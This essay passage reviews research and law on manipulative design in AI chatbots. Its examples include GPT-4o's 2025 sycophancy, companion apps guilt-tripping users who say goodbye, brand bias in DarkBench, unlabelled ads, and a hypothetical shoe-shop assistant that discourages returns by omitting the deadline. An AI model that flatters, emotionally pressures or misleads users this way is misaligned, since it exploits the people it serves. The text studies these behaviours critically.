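Some of the evidence supports this. The experiments in *Science* compared affirmation with criticism and had no neutral group, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral answers as approval, which makes a neutral group hard to construct. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a control group and found that ordinary chatbot conversations moved people's leanings slightly towards the middle, while more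 sycophantic ones left them roughly unchanged. Similarly, in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' wrong beliefs than a more sycophantic one. The harm in these studies is a missing correction, which matters to someone who came for advice but does not push her towards a new view.

Repeated agreement may have a larger effect. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. A sycophantic chatbot could make them increasingly confident in something false, even when they knew it might be sycophantic. These informed users quickly noticed obvious sycophancy and discounted what the chatbot told them, so moderate sycophancy was harder to resist. The result applies to ideal reasoners in a simulation, and the experiments with real people were too short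 to test it.

Even if agreement hardens people's views, OpenAI gains nothing from the hardening itself. A user who votes right after reading an answer has not yet apologised to her sister or refused to, so her vote cannot reward the model for that decision. In the simulated experiment, by contrast, a model talked users into risky actions and earned better ratings when they enjoyed them.

But the user also decides whether to approve of the chatbot's answer, trust it and come back, and here the company does favour an outcome. In the *Science* experiments, flattery moved all three decisions in the company's favour. By the definition used here, the April update steered users towards approving of ChatGPT, and its effect on their quarrels was a by-product.

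A model that wins approval through flattery steers its users in a way that a restaurant that cooks well does not. Diners who enjoy a meal are usually right about the food, but participants who gave flattering answers higher marks for quality, and called them objective, were mistaken about what they were rating. The model gained approval partly because flattery made its answers harder to judge.

### Who chose it, who knew and who gained

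OpenAI made users' approval one of its reward signals. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a *New York Times* report that daily and weekly return rates had also become decisive measures of success for ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI, the April model learned to flatter people in training, without anyone deciding that it should. The company's written rules for its models discouraged flattery. By contrast, the FTC says Amazon's managers knowingly kept their confusing page. However, The Decoder reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately trained sycophantic behaviour after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. If this is true of an earlier version of ChatGPT, someone once chose flattery, but that would not show that anyone chose the excess of April 2025.

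OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of them sensed a problem with this version before its release. Users recognised it within days. This was easier for them than for Amazon's customers, because extravagant praise is visible on the screen and easy to share. The flattery in the *Science* experiments was subtler and much harder to notice.

OpenAI probably gained little from the April update, since it withdrew that version so quickly. GPT-4o as a whole, however, was credited with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. It was also the model in most of the roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions that a victims' group has collected, although these cases do not establish what caused the delusions and are not specific to the April update. Many users felt that they had benefited from GPT-4o too. When OpenAI tried to retire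 it in August 2025, they protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew the model permanently in February 2026.

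## Dark patterns in companion and general-purpose chatbots

OpenAI published an account of how its April 2025 update came to flatter people. Companies rarely publish such accounts, so researchers studying commercial chatbots usually have only the chatbots' messages to work from. These messages can show that a chatbot steers its users, but not whether a person designed the tactic or it emerged from training.

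Some of the clearest examples of dark patterns come from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, a romantic partner or a source of emotional support. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so their owners gain when people stay longer.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation. People close most software without saying anything, but some say goodbye to a chatbot. Users did so in 23.2% of the conversations they examined from Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those from Flourish, a well-being app. In the longest conversations, the share was more than half. An app can respond to a goodbye before the user leaves.

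The researchers then collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six popular apps. They describe these as real farewells, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the reply. Two of them judged whether it was manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
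| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The figure that most people quote from this study, 37.4%, leaves out Flourish. With Flourish included, it is about 31%.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and some replies used more than one. The most common, found in about a third of these replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. In about 13%, the chatbot's character refused to let the user go, for instance by grabbing their arm. The two judges almost always agreed, but they had also drawn up the categories. A stricter judge might not count "You're leaving already?" as manipulative, since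 friends often say it to each other.

To find out whether the replies work, De Freitas and his colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built themselves. Participants then had to send a goodbye, after which they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The control group received a polite farewell, and the other groups received replies based on five of the tactics from the audit:

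| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| Chatbot would suffer | 42 | 0.93 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Refusal to let go | 63 | 1.59 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The promise of one more thing worked by making people curious, though they did not expect to enjoy the conversation more. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after the other replies. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one further message. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. One participant, whose chatbot said it feared being alone, assured it that it had been "more than enough".

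The experiment probably overstates the effect of emotional pressure. Unlike the polite farewell, the other replies gave participants something to answer, which may explain part of the difference. A neutral question would have been a better control. Participants also said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so they may not have particularly wanted to leave. On the other hand, they had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. A second experiment found the same effect after five minutes, but neither tested the effect after months of daily use.

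In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges in an imaginary app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 when the chatbot said it needed the user, and 74 when it refused to let the user go. It was 43 when the chatbot promised one more thing, which is not significantly different from the neutral farewell. The tactic that held people longest thus caused no detectable loss of goodwill, much like the mild dark pattern in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. A company that tested all these replies for both time spent and customers lost would keep this one.

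### A benchmark for general-purpose models

General-purpose models can also steer their users. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. The researchers wrote sample prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour, used language models to generate more, and reviewed the results, for a total of 660 prompts. Each model answered every prompt once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o judged the 9,240 answers.

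The last column below compares these judges with people who labelled a sample of the answers. It gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce:

| Category | What counts | Share of answers | Kappa, lowest and highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
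| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or false content on request | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting the chatbot as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to fit the user's beliefs | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

The average over all categories was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

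The judges were reliable on harmful content, where the answer is fairly obvious, but much less so on brand bias and sneaking. Simple agreement rates can obscure low reliability. Gemini's verdicts on sycophancy matched the human ones 89% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27, because sycophancy was rare and the two mostly agreed that it was absent. All three judges were also among the models tested. Kran and colleagues used three judges to limit favouritism, but they found that the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Google's models, which may be a case of favouritism.

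These figures cannot be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the prompts are designed to elicit it. In one of the user-retention prompts, a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to asks the chatbot to be a friend. A kind answer could easily be counted as a dark pattern. Harmful generation is not steering, since the user requested the content. Brand bias comes closest to steering as defined here, because the developer plainly favours one outcome.

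GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of its answers and Mistral 7B in 1%. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but they tested only the models' answers, which don't show whether a developer intended the bias. GPT-4 might recommend ChatGPT because somebody trained it to, or because its training text discussed ChatGPT far more than its rivals. The researchers also found that models from the same developer behave alike. They attribute this to the developer's values in one place and to shared training data in another, and their results fit both explanations.

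Companies have since replaced all 14 models. The researchers also could not test the private system prompts that companies add to their chatbots, so a chatbot may have behaved better or worse than the model it ran on.

### A list of 37 patterns, and what users notice

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, builds on earlier research into websites, games and other products. Joshi et al. collected the dark patterns described in that research, discarded those that could not apply to a chatbot, worked out how each of the rest might appear in one, and looked for examples. This left 37 patterns in five groups, which concern personal data, misleading information, prolonged use, false emotional connection and pressure to pay.

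Because the method works by analogy, the list includes patterns that nobody has yet seen in a chatbot, such as threatening to erase a companion's memories unless the user pays. The examples come from press reports and the researchers' own trials, so they show that a pattern has occurred but not how often. Some examples are debatable. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture, both asked the size of the room, as a furniture salesman would. The researchers classify this as "Privacy Zuckering", their name for getting people to share more than they intended, though they concede that such questions can be helpful.

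A few of the examples, like Amazon's orange button, can only be the work of a designer. Replika rewards users who log in every day for a week. ChatGPT reminds people to take a break after long use, but the button to keep chatting is large and black, while the option to stop is plain text that reads "This was helpful".

Other examples consist only of the chatbot's words. ChatGPT ended some answers with a teaser about what it could reveal next. Meta AI, asked to keep a secret, replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although a company's staff may read its chat logs. Joshi and colleagues accept that such messages may arise without anyone intending them, but argue that differences between platforms point to design choices.

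In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven situations, each with two chatbot replies, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral. Participants readily spotted false claims of authority, commercial motives, intrusive questions and groundless agreement. They often mistook flattery, politeness and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour, especially if they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. A minority noticed a tactic and preferred it anyway because it was comforting, convenient or fun.

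Participants saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one. Most users never get that comparison, so they probably notice less of the manipulation in everyday use. Some participants blamed the company and its developers, some the model and some the users, and many thought the blame was shared or unclear.

### Advertisements in the answers

When a company tells its chatbot to advertise, the steering clearly comes from the company. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built such a chatbot and tested it on 179 people. Their software identified the topic of each question, compiled a profile of the user from their messages, and picked a product at random from ten that suited the topic. It then instructed the model to work the product into its answer. For example, a request for help planning a weekend away might produce an itinerary that included a particular travel website.

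Participants thought they were testing an ordinary chatbot. They used either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements with a "Sponsored" label that they could click for an explanation. Conversations with advertisements contained about eight each.

Between two thirds and seven eighths of the people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. Some took the links for sources, which made the chatbot seem more trustworthy. The GPT-4o version with unlabelled advertisements scored higher for helpfulness and credibility than the version without any. Each group had only about 30 people, so this difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the advertisements put people off. About half of those shown the label said they never noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it.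 Once the researchers asked directly about advertising, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive.

Several participants told the chatbot to stop mentioning a product. GPT-4o tended to drop the advertisement and help the user, while GPT-3.5 struggled to do so. Both models had instructions to advertise, so the difference must come from how OpenAI trained them. A model's training therefore affects whether it follows an instruction to use such a tactic.

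Microsoft was already showing advertisements in its Bing chatbot when Tang and colleagues ran their experiment. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026), advertisements would appear below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation.

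Advertising in ChatGPT is arranged differently from advertising in the experiment. OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that advertisements do not influence answers, and that it labels them and keeps them visually separate. It chooses them by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI begins testing ads inside ChatGPT* adds that the company has ruled out advertisements near politics, health and mental health, and has promised not to sell conversations to advertisers.

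Outsiders could check part of the promise that answers are independent of advertising by putting the same questions to accounts with and without advertisements. But if a company judged new versions of its model partly by advertising revenue, a version that drew people towards shopping would score better, even if it had never been instructed to sell anything. Both kinds of account would then receive that version, so comparing them would not reveal the bias. A company that wants its answers to stay independent therefore has to keep advertising revenue out of its training and A/B tests, as well as its system prompt.

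### Persuasion on instruction

A chatbot can be very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a language model, and rated it again.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the model that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

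The models' advantage seems to come from supplying information faster. They wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In another of the experiments, models were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

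All these models were instructed to persuade, so the experiments measure their ability to do it. The debaters could also argue for a policy on request, but that doesn't show that they try to persuade people unasked. To find out whether a chatbot tends to steer people without instructions, researchers would have to let people discuss the same policies with a model that had been given no side to argue, then check whether their opinions moved and whether the movement favoured anything the model's owner wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which everyday conversations with chatbots shifted political views, but a shift that favours no particular direction is influence rather than steering.

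A model's ability to persuade still matters to anyone worried about steering, because an owner can make a persuasive model favor one side by adding one sentence to its system prompt. It also matters for training that rewards sales or longer conversations. Such training can only reinforce influence that a model is able to exert, so it has more to reinforce in a more persuasive model.

### Where a tactic came from

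Suppose a companion app answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you". The message could have come from at least four sources.

Someone may have asked for the clingy behavior in the system prompt or the character's description, and that person may not work for the company. Character.ai advertises millions of characters made by its users, and the audit picked popular ones at random. A user may have made a clingy character because they wanted one, and it may have become popular because others did too.

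The message may also come from fine-tuning, the further training in which a company teaches a model how to behave. Staff might have written examples in which the chatbot begs the user to stay, or only asked for a warm companion that keeps the conversation going, without specifying how. A third possibility is training on users' ratings or the length of their visits, which reinforces whatever behavior raises them. Finally, the model may be imitating people. Many people in novels, scripts and chat logs beg somebody not to go, and a model playing a lonely girlfriend could produce such a line without having been rewarded for it.

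| Source | Who found the tactic | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or character description | Whoever wrote it | The tactic disappears when the text is removed |
| Fine-tuning on staff's examples or criteria | Staff, if they specified it; otherwise training | The tactic appears after this stage, and the examples or criteria favour it |
| Ratings or length of use | Training | The tactic appears after this stage, and replies that used it had scored better |
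| Imitation of human text | Nobody, as a means of keeping users | The model already does it before any fine-tuning |

A company could separate these sources by experiment. Suppose, with invented figures, that it measures how often its chatbot answers a goodbye with guilt:

| | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 8% | 12% |
| After training on ratings | 30% | 34% |

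The prompt adds 4 points in either row and the training adds 22 in either column, so most of the guilt comes from the ratings. The original 8% comes from imitation or earlier fine-tuning. The company could tell which by testing the model as it was before any fine-tuning.

The effects of the sources may not simply add up. If the last figure were 60% instead of 34%, 26 points would appear only when the prompt and the training were both present. A prompt that asks for a devoted companion might have this effect if training on users' ratings had taught the model to show devotion by making users feel guilty. Neither the prompt writer nor the training team would have produced the tactic alone, and each could honestly blame the other.

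Outsiders can rarely run this experiment, because they have neither the prompt nor the earlier versions of the model. If an app is built on a model that anyone can download, they can at least test that model by itself. Otherwise they have to compare products, as De Freitas and his colleagues did with Flourish. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose, and the researchers take its clean record as evidence that design intent affects how an app behaves. That is plausible, but they had only one such app, and it may differ from the others in its model, prompt and characters as well as its owner's aims.

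They also note that the manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, and conclude that such replies are part of the apps' default behaviour. The apps therefore probably had not learned the tactic from that particular user. Any of the four sources could produce the tactic from the first conversation, so the timing does not distinguish between them.

De Freitas and colleagues therefore leave open one of the four questions about steering, namely who or what found the tactic. Nobody outside the companies knows. The companies set the objective by choosing businesses that earn more when people stay, and they stand to gain from the extra minutes if the tactic does not drive users away. It is also unclear whether they knew about the tactic before the audit, but they can know now because the results give a rate for each named app. Any of them could repeat the audit with a few hundred conversations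 and remove the replies that use the tactic, even without learning where they came from.

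## Laws that judge manipulative design by intent or by effect

A law against deliberate manipulation may not apply to a companion app's maker if the maker does not know what made its chatbot's replies clingy. The same problem can arise in an ordinary shop.

Suppose a shoe shop's website has an AI assistant that a software company trained to increase the shop's sales minus its refunds. A customer writes that her new shoes pinch and asks how to return them. The assistant suggests waiting, because leather usually softens after three weeks of wear. This may well be true, but people who buy online in the EU generally have only 14 days to change their minds, so a customer who follows the advice loses that right. Training reinforced such replies because they reduce refunds, and neither company has noticed.

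The software company wanted people to buy shoes and never thought about returns, so under Fogg's definition, which requires intent, the assistant does not persuade anyone to keep a pair. A law with the same requirement would not cover the assistant either. It would also give both companies a reason not to read the assistant's conversations, because what they learned could make them liable.

### Purpose and effect in the wording

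Lawmakers have mostly avoided a pure test of intent, but their wording varies. Goodwin's *Background* (2025) notes that EU laws describe dark patterns with verbs such as "coerce", "subvert" and "materially distort", which has caused some confusion. The main rules combine purpose and effect in different ways:

| Rule | Words about purpose | Words about effect |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | "Designed or manipulated"; the regulations treat intent as one factor | A "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice" |
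| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | None in the article; a recital mentions distortion "on purpose" | Deceiving or manipulating users, or materially impairing free and informed decisions; the recital adds "or in effect" |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | "Purposefully manipulative" techniques; "the objective" of distorting behaviour | "Or the effect" of distorting it; significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
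| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | None | Interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate" consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour |

Some scholars, including Susser and colleagues, treat manipulation as intentional, so a company could argue that an interface cannot "manipulate" anyone unless a person meant it to. But Article 25 and Article 10 also cover interfaces that "otherwise" distort decisions, so a regulator could avoid this argument by relying on the distortion.

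### The assistant under existing law

Under California's regulations, an interface may be a dark pattern even if the business did not intend its effect, if the business knows about the effect and does not fix it. Deliberate ignorance of the effect also counts against the business. But the regulations concern personal data, so they do not cover the assistant's advice about returning shoes. If training had taught the assistant to discourage people from opting out of the sale of their data, the state would have to prove that the assistant substantially impaired their choice. The company's ignorance would be relevant but would not decide the case.

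The Digital Services Act (DSA) does not cover the shop either. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and excludes practices covered by EU consumer or data protection law. A shop that sells only its own shoes is not an online platform. Even if a marketplace ran the assistant, the exclusion for consumer law would probably apply.

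That consumer law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers dealings with consumers before and after a sale. It is the existing EU rule that most clearly applies to the assistant. Even a practice that gives accurate information can be misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Deciding whether to use a right of return counts as such a decision. Courts can order a trader to stop without proof of intention or negligence. A regulator would therefore have to show that the assistant's advice gives customers a false impression, for instance that they lose nothing by waiting, and that this is likely to make them keep shoes they would have returned.

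The AI Act's ban is harder to apply. The word "purposefully" seems to exclude a tactic that nobody planned, but the European Commission interprets it more broadly in its February 2025 guidelines. Under these guidelines, the ban may cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that such techniques can exploit. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a company could still argue that the Commission interprets the word too broadly.

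Even if that argument failed, the ban would apply only if a regulator proved that the assistant used a manipulative or deceptive technique, that this appreciably impaired customers' ability to make an informed decision, and that the resulting decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Losing the price of a pair of shoes is probably not significant harm. The case would be much stronger if the same assistant discouraged people from returning a faulty electric heater.

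### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply directly in every member state. In the memorandum introducing the proposal, the Commission explains that the directive dates from before the "data and attention economy". Unlike the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces, Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, including a shoe shop.

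Article 10 covers how a trader operates an interface as well as how it designs one. That seems wide enough to include what the assistant tells customers, even if the shop argues that it designed only a chat window and the assistant wrote the words. The regulator would still have to prove that the assistant was likely to manipulate customers or distort their decisions.

An experiment could supply much of this evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop sends half the customers who ask about returns to the assistant and half to a page with a return label. If 60% of the first group and 75% of the second return their shoes, the assistant prevents 15 returns per hundred enquiries. Some of those customers may have received good advice, so the shop could test a third version that gives the same advice but adds the deadline for returns. If the rate rises to 74%, leaving out the deadline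 accounts for 14 of the 15 percentage points, and it is hard to call the original advice honest persuasion.

A regulator cannot easily run this test from outside. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 34 would let courts and authorities order a company to disclose evidence of how an online practice works, subject to trade-secret protection. Before the proposal appeared, the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) had asked for more, including a duty to keep design logs and run fairness tests. Without such a duty, a shop that never tested its assistant may have little to disclose.

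The effect may also be concentrated in a few people, as it was in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Suppose the assistant affects only the 5% of customers who are unsure of themselves, cutting their return rate from 75% to 15%. The overall rate falls by only three points. The general test of unfairness is based on the reaction of the average consumer, who notices nothing wrong.

The proposal allows a practice to be judged from the viewpoint of a vulnerable group if the trader could reasonably foresee the vulnerability. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this includes vulnerability caused by personal circumstances. But the circumstances must be grave enough to impair a person's judgement, and being unsure about shoes probably does not qualify. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal,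 a policy adviser at EDRi, points out that exhaustion, loneliness and money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer such weaknesses from behaviour.

### A blacklist and the means to extend it

The proposal also lists ten dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances. They include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), as well as messages that shame people for declining (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). To enforce the ban, a regulator would only have to show that a company used one of these patterns. The airline's pre-ticked insurance box would be illegal whether a designer or a program had ticked it.

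The shoe assistant's advice to wait does not obviously match any of the reported examples. It would come closer if the assistant kept pressing a customer to reverse her decision to return the shoes, because the list includes such repeated attempts. A company that screened its assistant only for the ten listed patterns could miss a manipulative pattern that is not on the list.

The Commission could add to the list by delegated act, a rule it adopts itself under powers granted by a law. This would be quicker than passing a new law, but the Commission could still add a tactic only after someone had noticed it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also expects a dispute over how far the power extends, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*,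 welcome the power but think it should cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital markets.

For large cross-border infringements, the Commission could itself investigate a company and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) gives the threshold as harm to consumers in at least two thirds of member states, together having two thirds of the EU's population. A single shoe shop is unlikely to reach it, but national authorities could still act, and consumers and competitors could bring their own claims.

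The shop could then try to recover its losses from the software company. William Fry reports that Article 36 gives a trader this right against business partners whose conduct contributed to the infringement, and that the recitals mention suppliers of algorithmic systems. The customer could then win her case against the shop without first proving which company was at fault.

### Addictive features and chatbots that cling

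Article 17 explicitly combines purpose with foreseeable effect. It applies to products that traders designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, and to products that they could reasonably have foreseen would do so. Adults would be able to switch off four kinds of feature, which Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) describes as follows:

- automatic play or other uninterrupted consumption without regular stopping points
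- notifications unrelated to the person's own activity
- rewards for using the service more often or at set times
- features that simulate a personal relationship

The last of these would cover some chatbots. William Fry notes that it includes persistent prompts to keep talking to an automated system, and that the recitals mention both AI companions and general chatbots. After De Freitas and colleagues published how often five companion apps responded manipulatively when users said goodbye, the apps' makers could hardly claim that they did not foresee the manipulation. The shoe assistant probably falls outside Article 17, because it discourages returns but does not keep people talking.

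The off switch is the most sharply criticized part of the proposal. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal answers that people can enjoy a service without wanting its owner to keep testing ways to hold them there. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that people learn to resent, and worries that a company could defend a manipulative feature by pointing to the switch. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the opt-out a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

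The evidence on defaults supports these critics. In the German experiment on cookie notices, people seldom changed the boxes, whether they started out ticked or empty, so an off switch would probably leave most users with the feature on. The Commission can fairly reply that some people like autoplay, but they could still turn it on if it were off by default.

Washington State's HB 2225, a 2026 measure on companion chatbots, requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a minor. These techniques include a chatbot feigning loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave, which a regulator could recognise from the conversation alone. They also include excessive praise "designed to" foster attachment. That wording depends on purpose, and a company could argue that nobody designed the praise. HB 2225 would not cover the shoe assistant,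 which is not a companion.

The Commission has also pursued addictive design under the DSA. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break that law, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. Meta can contest these findings. Designers created the first three features, but a program selects the recommendations each person sees, so a case that required proof of intent would be much harder to make about the recommendations than about the scrolling.

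### Agents that buy things

The proposal would also regulate software agents that can make contracts on a consumer's behalf. At first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen not to confirm any purchases. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report, describes the aim as preventing "double agents".

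William Fry suggests that the rule might never allow a shop's own assistant to buy from the shop without asking the customer, because the shop always has an interest in selling its goods. Lawyers quoted by CIOtrends wonder whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts under the rule as payment for proposing the sale.

This rule would not cover the shoe assistant when it discourages a return, because it is not proposing a contract. The rule works best for conflicts that a provider knows about, such as a commission. If an agent learned in training to favour one seller, without any payment, it could have the same effect on customers, but its provider would have nothing to disclose. Article 25 may be more useful to the woman with the tight shoes, because it would entitle her to reach a human in customer service when other means have failed. She would first have to realise that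 the assistant had failed her.

Companies including Apple, Google and TikTok argued during the consultation that existing law already covers these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech platforms*. They are partly right about the shoe assistant, since the 2005 directive covers it. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that existing law often prohibited deceptive design, but the practice spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. The blacklist would remove that burden for ten familiar tactics, but cases about unfamiliar ones would remain difficult.

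None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which may change considerably. It would apply 12 months after entering into force.

### Reading intent from behaviour

Some of the difficulty comes from treating manipulation as a single property. Carroll and colleagues (2023) instead ask four separate questions about a system, which we can apply to the shoe assistant.

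A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. One way to check is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action, through the person, to the reward. Here, the assistant's reply affects the customer's decision, which affects refunds and therefore the reward.

**Intent** requires the system to pursue that incentive reliably, as if it were planning for the result. Carroll and colleagues do not claim that the system has a mind.

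Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. A customer may know she is talking to a program without knowing that its training rewarded it when people kept their shoes. Surveys are an imperfect measure of covertness, because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to answer yes.

One definition of harm compares how a person fared with how she would have fared if the system had not acted. This comparison is fairly easy if the system led her to buy shoes that pinch, but if it changed her political views, the comparison requires a contested judgement about which views are better.

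Several tests for intent do not depend on what any human wanted. One, by Henry Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. The shoe assistant had an alternative, because it could have explained how to return the shoes. It could observe the result because its training data recorded refunds, and it benefited because fewer refunds raised its reward. Foresight is harder to establish, because a language model's expectations about the world are not written down anywhere an investigator can read them.

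Another test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. The software company could retrain the assistant in a simulation where its replies have no effect on refunds. If the retrained assistant stops telling people to wait, the original behaviour was probably a response to the reward. If it continues, it may be copying shop assistants in its training text. Only someone who controls the training can run this test, as with Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for recommenders.

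Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition, and they concede that researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in AI systems. Their tests also cannot replace a legal finding about a person, since a court cannot usefully punish an assistant. The tests are more useful as evidence against a company. If the assistant systematically discouraged returns, the tactic would show up in its conversations, and the company could have found it by checking them.

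### Whether the law should still require intent

One argument for requiring intent is fairness. A manager who reads that customers are losing their refunds and does nothing deserves more blame than one who never suspected it. Courts can make this distinction, as Judge Chun did in the Amazon case when he based the executives' potential liability on their knowledge or reckless indifference. Large fines for effects that nobody could have predicted would punish bad luck, and might make small companies afraid to use such software.

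A test based only on effect could also prohibit honest persuasion, because almost any useful system changes the people who use it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that learns which order of mathematics exercises teaches students best. Its reward depends on changing what students believe, and it must do so to be useful. They also warn that a test that ignores intent could cover accidents. A system that tries out replies during training may produce a harmful one once by chance and never learn to repeat it.

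These laws do not require proof that a human intended the particular tactic. They also do not ban influence as such, and a mathematics program that teaches well influences its students without deceiving them or impairing their choices. A regulator can distinguish a business practice from an accident by looking for a pattern, such as thousands of bad replies about leather shoes and a measurable fall in refunds, rather than a single bad reply.

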